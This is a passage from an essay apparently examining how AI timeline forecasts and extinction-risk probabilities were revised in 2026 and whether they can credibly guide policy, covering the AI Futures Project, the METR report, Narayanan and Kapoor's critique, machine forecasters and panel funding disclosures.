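The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The next revision brought the dates slightly closer (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A much larger change followed on November 10. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human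 AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

An honest forecaster should change a forecast in both directions. If Kokotajlo could have foreseen that his next revision would bring the date closer, he should have moved it closer already. The size of the November revision is harder to defend. The group attributed it mainly to a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. If a model is well calibrated, outcomes it rates that unlikely should happen only about once in 25 forecasts, so this is some evidence that the model was overconfident. Lifland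 and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and discuss several explanations without settling on one. METR's figure is also only an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their own group's scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. *AI 2027* had expected too much progress and the panels too little, so these errors do not support accusing forecasters as a whole of leaning one way.

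Other forecasters also changed their dates in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a wave of people reconsidering their forecasts in response to the METR report, though he also found many sceptics. If these forecasters all relied on that report, their revisions do not independently confirm one another. Republican critics had spent September attacking METR, so anyone who distrusts it can dismiss all the revisions at once.

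The November post also called for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. In April 2025, the group had insisted that its scenario was not a recommendation. By July 2026, it was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported. If the researchers think the danger is a year or two away, it is understandable that they would propose a response. But a reader who opposes a pause now finds the forecast and the policy in the same document, and that combination reduced trust in scientists in the German experiment on school closures and wolves.

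### The argument that these numbers should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust probabilities of AI extinction for nonpartisan reasons. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, starts from a principle of liberal government, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a 10% risk must therefore be able to explain where the 10% came from.

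Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid by counting small impacts and applying physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligent machine would do. The third way is to rely on forecasters' judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

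A good record elsewhere doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because the usual scores can't detect people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of each event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead on the Brier score.

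They also see several reasons why estimates might be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worry about extinction is common among people who take up forecasting. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses gives an unlimited penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to err upward. And once a tournament has published a median, later forecasters may stay close to it because they lack other evidence.

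Policymakers can then misread the figures. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

Much of this is persuasive, but the figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answer the same questions, luck affects both in nearly the same way, and about 80,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about 800 would be enough. Even 800 is far more rare-event questions than anyone has put to a human panel, and skill at predicting floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI. But researchers could detect a forecaster's exaggeration of small risks.

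One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom. A worried legislator could object that leaving companies alone also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof.

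A probability of AI catastrophe usually includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it, whereas a probability of an asteroid strike normally assumes that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. A forecaster might say 2% because they expect strict regulation, and a senator who quoted that figure as proof that regulation is unnecessary would be misusing it. The panel separates slow progress from rapid progress, but its published catastrophe figures don't separate a world with strong safety rules from one without them.

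Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, can help governments because forecasters can build a record on them. Narayanan is a co-author of the panel's founding paper, and Karger commented on a draft of the essay. A politician who cites them to dismiss AI forecasting altogether would go further than they do. They advise adopting policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or negligible, for which an official needs only a rough idea of the range.

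### Would a machine look neutral?

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves, and they belong to no political party. Superforecasters still outperformed them on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, when Good Judgment wrote about it in early 2026. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to pass superforecasters by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Those forecasts predate several much stronger models, and the panel has repeatedly underestimated AI, so the best systems may already match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. ForecastBench includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where machines benefit from plentiful data, but there is much less data on politics and rare disasters.

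An AI system could answer 800 questions about rare events in an afternoon, which nobody will pay 300 experts to do, and researchers could then check whether it exaggerates small risks. A sceptical legislator's staff could also ask several companies' models the same question, reword it, and see whether the answers change.

People can attach a political label to a machine as easily as to a person. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a short message about ChatGPT's partisan bias made it about a quarter less persuasive. It is especially hard for an AI forecaster to seem neutral about AI risk, because the companies that build the best systems would gain or lose billions from regulation. The public writing used to train a model also includes the published median forecasts, which the model might repeat, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear human forecasters do. An accurate machine might still be a useful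 check on human panels, especially if American and Chinese models agreed.

### What governments have used, and what panels disclose

Governments have paid for and used forecasting, though seldom for AI risk. Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Good Judgment advertises that it supplies forecasts to governments, but doesn't say which decisions they affected. The Virginia Department of Health's work with Metaculus is better documented, but it concerned an epidemic.

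The evidence shows that officials have read and quoted AI forecasts, but it shows no public decision that depended on a probability. Khan offered her own estimate. Vance, the most prominent known reader in the administration, came to AI forecasting through *AI 2027*, a narrative with dates, which fits Karger's remark about black-box numbers. Marcus believes that the scenario's ideas spread into Washington's thinking, but he describes the result as a policy built around the imminent arrival of powerful AI, and expecting that arrival might make an official want to race as easily as to slow down.

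Officials can learn a good deal about who funds a forecast. Murphy and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls as the panel's funders. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support for analysing forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997.

Murphy and colleagues also disclose panel members' ties to effective altruism, which is unusual. They counted anyone who had received money linked to the movement, endorsed it, or worked on AI safety or existential risk. By that broad definition, 14% of the people invited had ties, compared with 28% of those who took part. Giving these members less weight, which reduced their share to 12%, did not meaningfully change the overall results. This is good evidence that enthusiasm for effective altruism did not drive the panel's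 first results, which mostly concerned AI's abilities and uses. But this check came before the panel's questions about catastrophe, where the movement's members might differ more from everyone else. A suspicious reader could also object that the institute drew up the invitation list.

The policy researchers on the panel come from organisations with different politics, including AI Now, which criticises technology companies from the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which leans right. Murphy and colleagues weighted the public sample by party and made an extra effort to recruit Republicans over 50. Party is not among the characteristics they used to weight the experts, so a Republican aide can check that the public sample contains the right share of Republicans, but not how many of the 339 experts are Republicans.
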